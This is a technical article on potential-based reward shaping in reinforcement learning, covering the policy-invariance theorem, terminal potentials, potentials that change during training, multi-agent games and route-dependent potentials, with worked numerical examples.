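# Dynamic, learned and language-model-generated potential functions for reward shaping

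## What is a shaping potential, and what does its guarantee promise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Reward shaping means adding rewards during training to the ones that define the task, usually to mark progress when the task's own reward comes only at the end. The word "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 described training animals in complex behaviour through simpler steps.

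Extra rewards can also make an agent learn the wrong behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one family of extra rewards never changes which policies are best. In this family, the designer assigns each state a number, called its potential, and the extra reward for a move is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. The result holds whatever numbers the designer picks. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, under the name "transformation method".

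The theorem covers only potentials that stay fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restates this restriction for current methods. Many of these methods change the potential while the agent is learning, compute it from the agent's own estimates, or take it from a language model. How much of the guarantee still holds for them depends on the details of the original proof.

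### Learning from reward

The standard model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', a task reward R(s,a,s') for each such move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent's aim is to maximise its expected return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

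G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 35 to the return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

The Q-value of a policy, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The value V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s. Q* and V* are the values for an optimal policy. An agent that knew Q* would need no further planning, because it could choose the action with the largest Q* in each state.

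The agent usually does not know the transition law and has to estimate Q from experience. Q-learning, the textbook method, keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After each move from s to s' with reward r, it changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a target, which is one real reward plus the agent's estimate of later rewards. Updating an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) states that the table still converges to Q* if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the rewards are bounded, and both exploration and the learning rate shrink to zero.

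Those conditions put no useful limit on how long learning takes. In a task with a sparse reward, the agent might get 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move. If the table starts at zero, it stays at zero and the agent wanders at random until the first success, which changes only the entry for the last move. Each later success extends the changes back by one more move. In a corridor of 25 squares, the agent has to reach the goal 24 times before the entry for its first move changes. The obvious remedy is to reward progress towards the goal as well.

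### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward whenever it moved nearer to the goal and could move away again without a penalty. The learning had worked, since this was a good policy for the rewards the agent was getting.

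*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives a smaller version. Four states lie in a row before a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the last, which gives 100, and there is no discounting. If we add 3 for every move in the right direction, a forward move gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it moves forward and back. It can repeat this forever, and its total reward will eventually exceed any finite reward for reaching the goal.

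The fix is to subtract as much reward for a backward move as the designer adds for a forward one. Klassen gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. A forward move still earns 2, but a backward move earns −4, so the two together total −2, the same as without shaping.

### The theorem

The general form of that repair is potential-based reward shaping. A potential function Φ assigns a number to each state, and the shaping reward for a move from s to s' is

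F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent trains on R + F. The 1999 theorem guarantees that R + F and R have the same optimal policies, a property known as policy invariance.

The quickest proof adds up the shaping rewards along one path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the discounting that the return applies to them. The first three are:

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure, and both times with the same power of γ. The middle terms cancel, and the sum folds up like a telescope. After T moves the shaped return G' is

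G' = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the path never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, then the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, so G' = G − Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore changes the return by an amount that depends only on the starting state.

The same holds for every path that starts with action a in state s, and so for their average:

Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

There is no action in Φ(s). In any given state, shaping lowers the Q-values of all the actions by the same amount and leaves their order alone. If two actions have Q-values of 5 and 7 and the state has a potential of 4, the shaped values are 1 and 3, and the second action is still better by 2. (A potential that depends on the action as well breaks this step and needs an argument of its own.)

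Ng and colleagues derived the same equation differently, starting from the Bellman equation, which sets each Q-value equal to the expected reward plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state. Its solution is Q*. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, whose solution is Q* − Φ. The identity also holds for every policy, so a policy that falls 2 short of the optimum in the original problem falls 2 short in the shaped one. Nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal, just as optimal ones stay optimal.

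The algebra holds only under two conditions. First, the γ in the shaping reward must equal the agent's discount factor. If it is some other number β, each arrival in a state leaves a remainder of (β − γ) times that state's potential, and the agent can collect these remainders by choosing which states to visit. Second, each potential must have the same value when it is added as when it is subtracted, which is always true of a fixed potential.

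The 1999 paper also contains a converse, which people often overstate. If a shaping reward is not the discounted difference of some potential, then there is some decision process, with some transition law and some task reward, in which adding it makes a worse policy optimal. This does not imply that the shaping reward does harm in the task at hand. According to the abstract, other transformations may mislead "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". Potential-based shaping is the only safe choice for a designer who knows nothing about how the world responds to actions, but a designer who knows more may have others. In a task that never ends, for instance, a bonus of 1 for every optimal action is harmless, because the policies that collect the most task reward also collect the most bonus. The bonus is also useless, since assigning it requires having already solved the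 task. In a world with different transitions, the same bonus could reward a mistake.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) suggests that a designer must know quite a lot about the environment before other forms of shaping become safe. The original converse assumes that any state might follow any other. This paper's version lets the designer rule out some moves in advance, as in a grid where the walls are unknown but the agent can't jump across the map. Potential-based shaping remains the only safe addition as long as the agent might still be able to choose among the remaining next states, meaning that whenever two different states can follow the current one, a different action could lead to each. Other forms become safe when the designer knows more than that. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterises the full set of reward transformations that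 preserve the optimal policies of a given task, which includes more than potential-based shaping.

### Why the last potential must be zero

The term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes from the telescoping sum when the path runs forever, but many tasks have episodes that end at a goal, a crash or a time limit, and there the term remains. For an episode of N moves, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the shaped return as the original return plus γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent can influence the final state but not the starting one, so the final state's potential acts as an extra reward for ending there.

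In his example, an agent in a state with potential 0 can take one action that leads to an ending with task reward 0, or another that leads to an ending with task reward 100. Suppose the designer has misjudged the endings and given the first a potential of 1000 and the second a potential of 10.

| Ending | Task reward | Potential | Shaped reward at γ = 0.9 | Shaped reward with both potentials at zero |
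|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 0 | 1000 | 900 | 0 |
| Better | 100 | 10 | 109 | 100 |

The shaped agent heads for the worse ending for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, which covers practically every discount factor in use. Elsewhere on the map, a misjudgement of this size could only have slowed the agent down, because the next move would have taken the 1000 away again. Here the agent keeps the 1000 because the episode ends before it can make another move.

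Setting the terminal potential to zero restores the theorem, because the leftover term vanishes and the shaped return is again G − Φ(s₀). The final shaping reward then subtracts the potential of the state the agent leaves. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward, rather than the last potential, to zero. He withdrew the proposal because it only moves the problem back one step. The sum then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state, and the agent can choose among those states too. The 1999 paper had not closed the gap either. It left shaping rewards undefined for actions taken in a goal state, which never occur, and did not consider the goal state's potential, which enters the shaping reward for the move into that state.

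Even with a single terminal state, a nonzero terminal potential can cause harm if rewards are discounted. In Klassen's row of states, the goal has a potential of 9, which is harmless because there is no discounting and every route to the goal ends with the same 9. With discounting, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on how many steps the agent takes, so a positive terminal potential rewards finishing sooner and a negative one rewards finishing later.

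The zero-potential rule also applies when a time limit ends an episode. The state where the episode stops is its terminal state, so Grześ requires that state's potential to be zero in that episode, though the same state can have its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it. This exception is easy to overlook. A potential function computed for every state will rarely be zero where episodes stop, so the programmer has to set it to zero explicitly.

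### A fixed potential is a head start

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents to show how a fixed potential Φ affects learning. The first agent starts from some table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward. The second receives no shaping reward, but its table starts at Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). If both agents learn from the same sequence of experiences, their tables change by the same amounts at every step.

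The proof is by induction. Suppose that the two tables have changed equally so far. For the first agent, the shaping reward adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the bracket in the update. For the second, Φ(s') was added to the next state's estimate for every action, so taking the maximum leaves it unchanged and discounting turns it into γΦ(s'). Subtracting the old estimate contributes −Φ(s). The brackets are therefore equal, so both tables next change by the same amount.

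The two agents therefore also behave alike if they choose actions by the differences between Q-values rather than by their absolute size. Nearly all the usual rules work this way. The greedy rule takes the action with the highest value, the ε-greedy rule does the same except for an occasional random move, and the Boltzmann rule gives each action a probability that grows with its value. Under all three, adding the same constant to the Q-values of every action in a state leaves the probability of choosing each action unchanged.

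For small problems whose values are stored in a table, Wiewiora therefore advised skipping the shaping reward and writing the potential into the table before training. The result extends to Sarsa, the algorithm family used in the bicycle experiments, and to other methods that learn from successive estimates. It also makes the theorem less surprising, because Q-learning eventually overwrites its initial guesses, good or bad.

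The equivalence holds only when the agent stores its estimates in a table and the potential is fixed, and these limits matter for nearly all later work. In a continuous world, the agent instead stores its estimates in a function with adjustable parameters, often a neural network, which may be unable to represent the potential as a starting point. Wiewiora expected shaping to keep an advantage in such cases. Devlin and Kudenko proved that no initial table reproduces the effect of a potential that changes during training.

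### The same goal, but not always sooner

The theorem guarantees that shaping with a potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but not that it makes learning faster. It places no limit on how many moves an agent needs to find an optimal policy, and it does not determine which policy the agent has when the training budget runs out.

Ng and colleagues report that shaping substantially reduced learning time in two grid worlds. In the first, a square grid, the goal was in the corner opposite the start, each step gave a reward of -1, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one. The potential was minus the number of squares left to cross, divided by 0.8, as a rough estimate of each state's true value. In the second, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with the number of flags collected.

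The ideal potential is the optimal value function, Φ = V*. By the shift identity, every optimal value in the shaped problem is then zero. In each state, the expected shaped reward is zero for an optimal action and negative for a suboptimal one, so the agent could in principle tell them apart after one step, without waiting to reach the goal.

Even the optimal value function V* can fail to help when used as the potential Φ. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal, and varied only the initial Q-values. When these were 1 or −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. When they were 0, it converged fast but took many more steps to settle. An initial value within 0.01 of zero, chosen to be slightly pessimistic about the best actions, avoided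 both problems.

The first update explains why. If every entry starts at the same value Q₀, the entry for an action rises only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. When Q₀ is 1, the entry for every action falls, including the correct one, so the agent has to try all the others before it returns to the correct one. When Q₀ is −1, the entry for even a wrong action can rise, and the agent then repeats that action instead of trying something new. Wiewiora had warned more generally that initial values below the true ones can make the time to find a goal exponential in the size of the problem. This applies to shaping because a potential is a set of initial values.

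Discounting can make the shaping reward negative even when the agent makes progress. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent moves from a state with potential 50 to a better one with potential 50.4. The shaping reward is 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1. The shaping rewards still add up correctly over the whole path, but an agent early in training has not seen the whole path.

Müller and Kudenko propose to correct for a bad start by adding a constant, b/(γ − 1), to the potential of every non-terminal state, which changes the shaping reward of every ordinary step by b. Because terminal potentials must stay at zero, the shaping reward of the final step changes by b/(1 − γ) instead. With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.1, the agent receives an extra 10 at every ending, good or bad. The optimal policy stays the same, but early in training the agent may rush to the first ending it knows. If b is negative, it may avoid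 every ending, including the goal.

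## Does the guarantee survive when the potential changes during training?

A designer who fixes a potential before training has to judge every state in advance. It would often be easier to let a program work out the potential while the agent gathers experience, and Devlin and Kudenko list four works from 2004 to 2010 that did this. The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential, so none of them had a proof. In one of the four, a 2004 thesis, A. Laud argued that an agent cannot settle on a policy until its rewards have stopped changing. Most of these systems therefore made sure that the potential settled first, but the agent in the one system that did not still found an optimal policy.

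In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee holds even if the potential changes at any time and never settles, provided that the shaping reward uses the potential each state had when the agent reached it. Researchers now cite this result as general permission to change the potential during training. Müller and Kudenko (2026), for example, rely on it in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* to keep improving a potential throughout training. The condition about timing is easy to miss because the usual formula, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), doesn't include time.

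### One value for each visit

Devlin and Kudenko make time part of the potential. If the agent arrives in state s at time t and in state s' at the later time t', the shaping reward for the move is

F(s,t,s',t') = γΦ(s',t') − Φ(s,t)

The shaping reward for a move uses the potentials of the two states, each as it was when the agent arrived in that state. Suppose the agent enters a state whose potential is 3, and the potential rises to 8 before the agent leaves. The move out still subtracts 3. If the agent comes back while the potential is 8, the move in adds 8 (discounted) and the next move out subtracts 8. This rule is called matched pairing. A program can follow it by computing the potential once on each arrival, storing the number, and using it for both the move in and the move out.

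The proof repeats the telescoping argument with times attached. Take any sequence of states and actions, and let r_j be the task reward for move j, counting from zero. The shaped return is

G' = Σ γ^j [r_j + γΦ(s_(j+1), t_(j+1)) − Φ(s_j, t_j)]

Splitting the bracket gives three sums:

G' = Σ γ^j r_j + Σ γ^(j+1) Φ(s_(j+1), t_(j+1)) − Σ γ^j Φ(s_j, t_j)

The first sum is G, the return without shaping. In the second, the power of γ, the state and the time all have the index j+1, so it is the sum of γ^j Φ(s_j, t_j) from j = 1 onwards. The third sum has exactly the same terms and one more, Φ(s₀, t₀), at j = 0. Subtracting leaves

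G' = G − Φ(s₀, t₀)

Averaging over all the sequences that can follow action a in state s at time t then gives

Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,t)

The agent has already arrived in s when it chooses an action, so Φ(s,t) is fixed and is the same for every action. Shaping therefore doesn't change the ranking of the actions.

The cancellation never compares a state's potential on one visit with its potential on another. The potential can jump between visits, or come from a random number generator, and each visit still cancels separately. The shaped Q-values do move whenever the potential moves, but in any one state they all move together. (Whether the potential may also depend on the agent's history, or on what the agent has learned, is a separate question.)

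### Bounds and endings

The 2012 derivation cancels two infinite sums, which is valid only if the potentials don't grow too fast. It also doesn't cover what happens when an episode ends. Bahrpeyma states both conditions explicitly. After T moves, the shaped return is G + γ^T Φ(s_T, t_T) − Φ(s₀, t₀), and the guarantee requires the middle term to vanish.

In a task that never ends, the discounted potential of the current state goes to zero over time if γ is below 1 and a single bound holds for the potentials of all states at all times. Jenner and colleagues point out that even a fixed potential can be unbounded if there are infinitely many states, such as the integers. A changing potential can be unbounded even with only a few states. Suppose the potential of one state, x, starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step (about 11% when γ = 0.9), while all other potentials are zero. An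 agent that enters x gets a shaping reward worth exactly 1 when discounted back to the start. Staying in x adds no shaping reward, because the growth of the potential offsets the discount. Leaving x adds a shaping reward worth −1 on the same scale, so shaping gives the agent an incentive to stay there forever that isn't part of the original task.

In an episodic task, every version of the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, just as a fixed potential must be. Bahrpeyma's wording is slightly looser, allowing any terminal potential that does not depend on the preceding action, with zero as the usual choice. With discounting, however, any other constant still gives the agent a reason to shorten or lengthen the episode, so only zero is safe in general.

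When a time limit cuts an episode short, the discount factor and the time limit together determine whether the leftover potential is negligible. Some programmers leave it in place because they assume discounting has made it small. For navigation episodes with a limit of 324 steps, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an upper bound on the leftover of γ³²⁴ times the largest potential. This is about 4% of the largest potential with γ = 0.99, but about 72% with γ = 0.999.

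### When the two ends do not match

The most natural way to program the shaping reward breaks matched pairing. After each move, the program looks up the potentials of the old state and the new one, both in the version of the potential that is current at that moment. If Φ_k is the version in use when the program scores move k, the shaping reward is

γΦ_k(s_(k+1)) − Φ_k(s_k)

With matched pairing it would be γΦ_(k+1)(s_(k+1)) − Φ_k(s_k), because the next move will subtract the potential of s_(k+1) in version k+1. The two expressions differ only in the potential of the new state. Adding up that difference along the path, with discounting, gives the amount by which the mismatched return is wrong:

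Σ γ^(k+1) [Φ_k(s_(k+1)) − Φ_(k+1)(s_(k+1))]

Each bracket is the amount a state's potential falls between the move that adds it to the reward and the move that subtracts it. The agent gains the difference when the potential falls and loses it when the potential rises. The sum covers the states the agent visits, so the agent can make it larger by changing its route.

A potential that changes during training can change the best policy even in a two-move episode. Suppose an agent can reach the end of an episode through state x, for a task reward of 1.0, or through state y, for 0.9, with no discounting. State y has a potential of 0.5 in version 0 of the potential function and 0 from version 1 onward. All other states have a potential of 0 in every version.

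| Route and pairing | Shaping on first move | Shaping on second move | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Via x, either pairing | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Via y, matched | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Via y, mismatched | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

With the mismatched reward, the agent gains 0.5 for entering y and loses nothing when it leaves, so it prefers the worse route. The matched reward uses the new value of y, which is 0, for both moves. Using the old value for both would also have been safe, because the agent would have gained 0.5 on arrival, lost 0.5 on departure, and again ended with 0.9.

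The error can also build up. If y's potential returned to 0.5 before every visit and fell to 0 before every departure, the agent would gain 0.5 each time it passed through, and circling through y could earn more reward than finishing the task. The bicycle example had the same problem, but here the shaping reward looks potential-based in the code. Conversely, if a program raises a state's potential just after the agent arrives, because the visit has shown the state to be promising, the agent loses more on leaving than it gained on arriving, so it has a reason to avoid the state.

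None of this happens if the program changes the potential only between episodes. Φ_k and Φ_(k+1) are then the same function throughout an episode, so every bracket in the sum is zero and both ways of computing the shaping reward give the same number. Because the potential is fixed within each episode, the 1999 theorem applies to each episode separately, as long as terminal potentials are zero.

A task that never ends has no such gap between episodes. If the program updates the potential every thousand steps, one bracket in every thousand can be nonzero. Storing the arrival value removes that one too. (Replay buffers, which let an agent train on the same moves long after making them, bring complications of their own.)

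### Fading the shaping out

Designers often want shaping to be strong early in training and to disappear later. A potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged whether or not it fades, but a poor one can slow learning for a long time, and fading reduces this effect.

The usual method is to multiply the shaping reward by a weight w_k that falls from 1 to 0:

w_k [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)]

Bahrpeyma points out that this loses the guarantee, even if Φ itself is fixed. The weighted potential, w_kΦ, is a changing potential, so each end of the move needs the weight that belongs to it:

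γw_(k+1)Φ(s') − w_kΦ(s)

With the first formula, the leftover along a path is the sum of γ^(k+1) (w_k − w_(k+1)) Φ(s_(k+1)). While the weight falls, this acts as a small reward for being in high-potential states, whether or not the agent is getting closer to the goal.

Suppose there is no discounting, reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and the weight falls from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.01. An agent starts at potential 0 and first moves to a state next to the goal with a potential of 50, which gives it a shaping reward of 50. If it moves to the goal straight away, it loses 49.5, because the weight is now 0.99 and the goal's potential is zero. If it waits there for a hundred steps first, the weight reaches zero, so it loses nothing when it moves to the goal and its total is 150. An agent trained on this reward learns to wait beside the goal. With the second formula, the agent loses 0.5 for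 each step it waits, and its total is 100 however long it waits.

The error in an episode is at most the largest absolute potential multiplied by the total change in the weight during that episode. If the weight falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a million steps and an episode lasts 200 steps, the weight changes by 0.0002 per episode, so with potentials of up to 50 the error is at most 0.01. An error this small matters only when the best policies have nearly equal returns. If the weight changes only between episodes, there is no error.

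Pairing the weights correctly takes almost no extra work, yet it seems to be rare. Bahrpeyma's survey found no scheduled method that pairs them this way among those it examined, though it was not a systematic search. The scheduled methods it describes multiply a fixed extra reward by a changing weight, and those extra rewards were not designed to satisfy the theorem.

### A maze with random potentials

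Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem with deliberately bad potentials. An agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step gave a reward of −1, reaching the goal gave 100, and the episode restarted if the agent had not arrived after 1000 steps. The agent used tabular Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.05 and no discounting. Its probability of taking a random action fell from 40% to zero over the first 500 episodes.

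The researchers compared three versions of the agent. The first received no shaping. For the second, the program drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered a state. The third also received a new random potential on every move, but between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, so states further away tended to have higher potentials. Neither potential ever settled. Each version trained for 1000 episodes, and the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times.

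All three versions learned the 41-step route. The two shaped versions took longer than the unshaped one, and the version with potentials between 0 and 50 was the slowest. Devlin and Kudenko explain that this potential contains no information, whereas moving away from the goal is sometimes right in a maze. They describe the result as the first published case of an agent converging with a shaping reward that was known never to converge. This contradicts the view that the potential must converge before the agent can.

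The experiment is a weaker test of learning than this description suggests, because the potentials kept changing but their averages were constant. A random number between 0 and 50 is 25 on average, so the shaping reward for an ordinary move was 25 − 25 = 0 on average. The agent was in effect learning from the true reward plus noise, and a table that changes by a small fraction at each update averages out such noise. In the version biased away from the goal, the average potential was half the distance, which is an ordinary fixed potential, though a misleading one. A potential that drifts steadily while the agent learns would be harder to follow. The theorem still guarantees that the optimal policies stay the same in that case, but not that a particular learning algorithm will find one.

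### Why no starting table can replace a changing potential

With a fixed potential, an agent that receives shaping learns like an unshaped agent whose Q-table starts with the potential's values. Devlin and Kudenko showed where the argument for this equivalence fails if the potential changes. They compared a shaped agent with an unshaped one whose Q-table starts with the potential's initial values, both learning from the same experience.

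The two tables change by the same amounts until the agents enter a state s' whose potential has changed since the start. The shaped agent's update then contains the new potential of s', while the other agent's table still contains the old one. For the action that led to s', the two updates differ by

αγ[Φ(s',t') − Φ(s',t₀)]

where α is the learning rate and t₀ is the start of training. The entries for the other actions in the same state do not change. If α = 0.5, there is no discounting and the potential of s' has risen from 0 to 10, then the shaped agent's entry for that action gains 5 on the other agent's. If the action had been 3 behind the best alternative, the shaped agent now prefers it and the other agent does not.

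For a single agent, this difference is temporary. Devlin and Kudenko argue that, under the usual conditions for Q-learning, the two agents explore differently but both end up with an optimal policy. Rewriting the table whenever the potential changes would not restore the equivalence, because it would erase what the agent has learned. A smaller correction during training might preserve that learning, but it would no longer be a choice of starting values.

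Unlike a table of starting values, a changing potential can therefore use information that becomes available only after training begins, and it can keep redirecting the agent's exploration throughout training.

### Several agents learning at once

When several agents share a world, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so the guarantee needs a different form. The standard model is a stochastic game. In each state, every agent chooses an action, their combined actions determine the next state, and each agent has its own reward. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, where no agent could increase its return by changing only its own policy.

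Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that shaping with a fixed potential leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. If all but one agent's policies are held fixed, the telescoping sum applies to the remaining agent's return, so shaping changes the return of each of its policies by the same amount. Any policy that was a best response to the others is therefore still a best response. The same is true of every other agent, whether or not it receives shaping and whatever its potential. The 2012 paper applies this argument to changing potentials and reaches the same result with matched pairing.

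Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved a converse for games as well. If the shaping rewards are not potential-based, there may be some game in which they change the equilibria. The proof covers fixed potentials that are zero in terminal states. Like the single-agent converse, it does not imply that non-potential-based rewards do harm in every game.

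Preserving the equilibria of a game is a weaker guarantee than preserving a single agent's optimal policies. A single agent's optimal policies all have the same return, so it makes little difference which one the agent finds. A game can have several equilibria with very different returns, and the theorem does not determine which one the agents will reach. The convergence proof for Q-learning doesn't settle this either, because it assumes a fixed environment, and each agent's environment changes as the others learn. Shaping changes how an agent explores, which changes what all the agents experience and can lead them to a different equilibrium.

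The 2011 paper demonstrates this in a two-agent game based on one by Craig Boutilier. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky state. In the risky state, both agents choose between two actions and receive 10 if they pick the same one and −10 otherwise. Coordinating on either action is an equilibrium, and so is taking the safe route. Failing to coordinate is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better by taking the safe route.

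Four sets of agents trained for 100,000 episodes, 100 times each:

| Extra reward | Values | Where the agents settled |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Coordination 72% of the time |
| Helpful potential | 5 at the start, 10 in the risky state, 15 for coordinating | Coordination 100% of the time |
| Misleading potential | 5 at the start, 10 in the risky state, 15 for failing to coordinate | The safe route; coordination 0% of the time |
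| Bonus not based on a potential | 5 at the start, 10 in the risky state, 30 for failing to coordinate | Failure to coordinate |

The misleading potential moved agents that would usually have earned 10 to a route that pays 9. But it could not make them settle on failing to coordinate, because the next move subtracts whatever the potential adds when they reach that state. The bonus in the last row is never subtracted, so failing to coordinate pays −10 + 30 = 20, against 10 for coordinating, and becomes a new equilibrium. Agents with the misleading potential also settled sooner, after 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for those without shaping.

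In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko tested changing potentials in a similar game whose safe route gave a reward of only 5. Each agent drew its own random potential when it entered a state and subtracted that value when it left. In one version the potentials ranged from 0 to 50, so the shaping rewards were often larger than any reward in the game itself. In the other they ranged from 35 to 50 for the state that follows a failure to coordinate and from 0 to 15 for every other state. The agents trained for 500 episodes in each of 100 runs, and they never settled on failing to coordinate.

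Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time, and both kinds of random shaping raised this figure. Random numbers contain no information about the game, so the improvement must have come from the change in exploration, as Devlin and Kudenko also explain. A better result in a game with several learners is therefore poor evidence that a potential guides the agents well, unless the experiment also compares it with a random one.

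The training settings also strongly affected the unshaped agents. They coordinated 72% of the time in 2011 but less than 10% in 2012, even though the safe route was less attractive in 2012. The 2012 agents had far fewer episodes and explored less as training went on, so many of them probably settled on the safe route before learning to coordinate.

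## What may a changing potential depend on?

The 2012 theorem lets a potential change at any time, but its proof is about whole returns, which most learning algorithms never compute. Q-learning instead bootstraps from the stored values of the next state, which is valid only if the rewards that follow a state do not depend on how the agent got there. When the potential depends on the agent's route, these rewards also depend on the route, even with matched pairing.

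### Two routes to one state

A made-up example shows the gap. An agent chooses between actions a and b, which both lead to state m, and one more move ends the episode. There is no discounting, and the task reward is 0 for a and 0.5 for b. The start and the end have a potential of 0. The potential of m is 1 if the agent arrived by a and 0 if it arrived by b. Shaping adds this potential on the move into m and subtracts the same amount on the move out.

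| Action | Task reward | Shaping on entering m | Shaping on leaving m | Full return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| b | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The full returns rank b ahead of a by 0.5, just as they would without shaping. But suppose the agent uses Q-learning and stores a single value for m. Leaving m sometimes costs 1 and sometimes costs nothing, and the agent has no record of which arrivals led to which, so the stored value settles near the average. If a share p of the arrivals came by a, that average is −p. The agent then estimates the two actions as follows:

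- Q(a) = 0 + 1 − p
- Q(b) = 0.5 + 0 − p

The agent prefers a by 0.5 whatever p is, so more experience does not correct the mistake. Once the agent chooses a nearly every time, p is close to 1, and the agent values a at 0, which is right, and b at −0.5, which is too low by 1.

The bonus for entering m and the penalty for leaving it should cancel. Here the learner credits the bonus to the action that earned it but averages the penalty over all arrivals in m. In general, a one-step learner overvalues a move into state s' by γ times the difference between the potential on that arrival and the average potential over all arrivals in s'. The error disappears if the average potential is the same for every route into s'.

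An agent that updated the value of its first action towards the full return would learn the correct values, 0 and 0.5. So would an agent that stored two values for m, one for each way of reaching it. Storing two values in effect adds to the state whatever the potential depends on.

Devlin and Kudenko's experiments did not test this problem. In both the maze and the coordination game, the program drew each random potential from a range that depended only on the state the agent was entering. A state's potential varied from visit to visit, but its average did not depend on the route the agent took to get there.

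*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a potential over the list of states the agent has visited, so the potential depends on the route. It argues from the shaped return that the best action in any given state stays the same. That is correct for whole returns, but it is not enough for a learner that keeps one value per state. If passing through a subgoal raises the potential of every later state, such a learner can assign a higher value to a detour through the subgoal than to a direct route to the same place, even if the direct route earns more task reward. Adding the subgoals reached so far to the learner's state removes the problem.

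### Five kinds of dependence

Bahrpeyma distinguishes five things a potential might depend on and asks how much the state must contain in each case. The review, a single-author preprint from August 2026, presents this analysis as its own synthesis, not as part of the 2012 theorem.

| What the potential depends on | Example | State over which the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| A schedule fixed in advance | A weight that falls with each training step | The original state and the time |
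| A Markov summary of experience | A belief about where the goal is, or a set of visit counts | The original state and the summary |
| The learner's internal quantities | Q-values, the contents of a replay buffer, the current policy | The original state and all of those quantities |
| The full history, with no adequate summary | A potential that can differ for every sequence of past moves | The history itself |
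| Information from the future | An arrival potential recomputed from later data | None |

Even a fixed schedule can favour one route over another, because routes take different amounts of time. Suppose the potential of m equals the number of steps since the episode began. It is then 2 when an agent reaches m by a two-step route and 5 when it takes a five-step route. A one-step learner that stores a single value for m and does not discount gives the longer route a false advantage of 3. The advantage disappears if the state includes the step count. A schedule spread over a whole training run does much less harm, because the potential hardly changes in a few steps.

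A summary is Markov if its next value depends only on its present value and the agent's latest move. In the example with two routes, one bit recording how the agent arrived would be enough. A belief works the same way. An agent looking for a key might enter the same corridor before and after searching a room. The corridor's potential can differ between the two visits, and the learner can account for this if its state includes its belief about where the key is.

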